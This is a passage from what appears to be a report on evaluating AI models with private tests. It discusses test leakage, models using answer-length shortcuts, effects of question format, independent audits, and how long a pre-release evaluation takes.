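Keeping a test private makes leakage much less likely, but it can still happen. Question-writers may base an item on a published case, for example. An evaluator who tests a model on the developer's servers has to send the questions there and trust the developer not to train on them.

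Keeping a test private doesn't stop models from using shortcuts. If the test's writers make the right answers more detailed than the wrong ones, a model can find them by choosing the longest option, even if it has never seen the test. The small language model that outscored radiologists without seeing any X-rays had learned its shortcuts from practice questions, not from the test itself.

A question's format can also inflate a model's score on a private test. On Meta's private biology knowledge test, its model scored 69.5% on questions with one right answer and 28.7% on questions with several. This gap doesn't measure shortcuts, because the two sets contained different questions and those with several right answers are harder to get right by guessing. But it shows that an outsider learns little from a single score on a private test without knowing the format.

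The bigger drawback of a private test is that outsiders cannot inspect the questions. O'Brien and colleagues could find the length cue in WMDP because anyone can download the benchmark. Only the people who hold a private test's questions can look for such faults, and they have less reason to look than a critic does.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for details that are too sensitive to publish. The developer can give them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The same body could run the audit and publish the six scores from the first table in this section, which would reveal nothing an attacker could use.

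The audit could fit into the time available before a model's release. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13. Recruiting 30 virologists in that time would be difficult, but their scores do not depend on the model being tested. A test-maker could collect their scores on all three versions once and reuse them for every new model, so only the model's answers would have to be collected before a release. The disguised questions would have to stay private too, and the test-maker would need new ones if they leaked.
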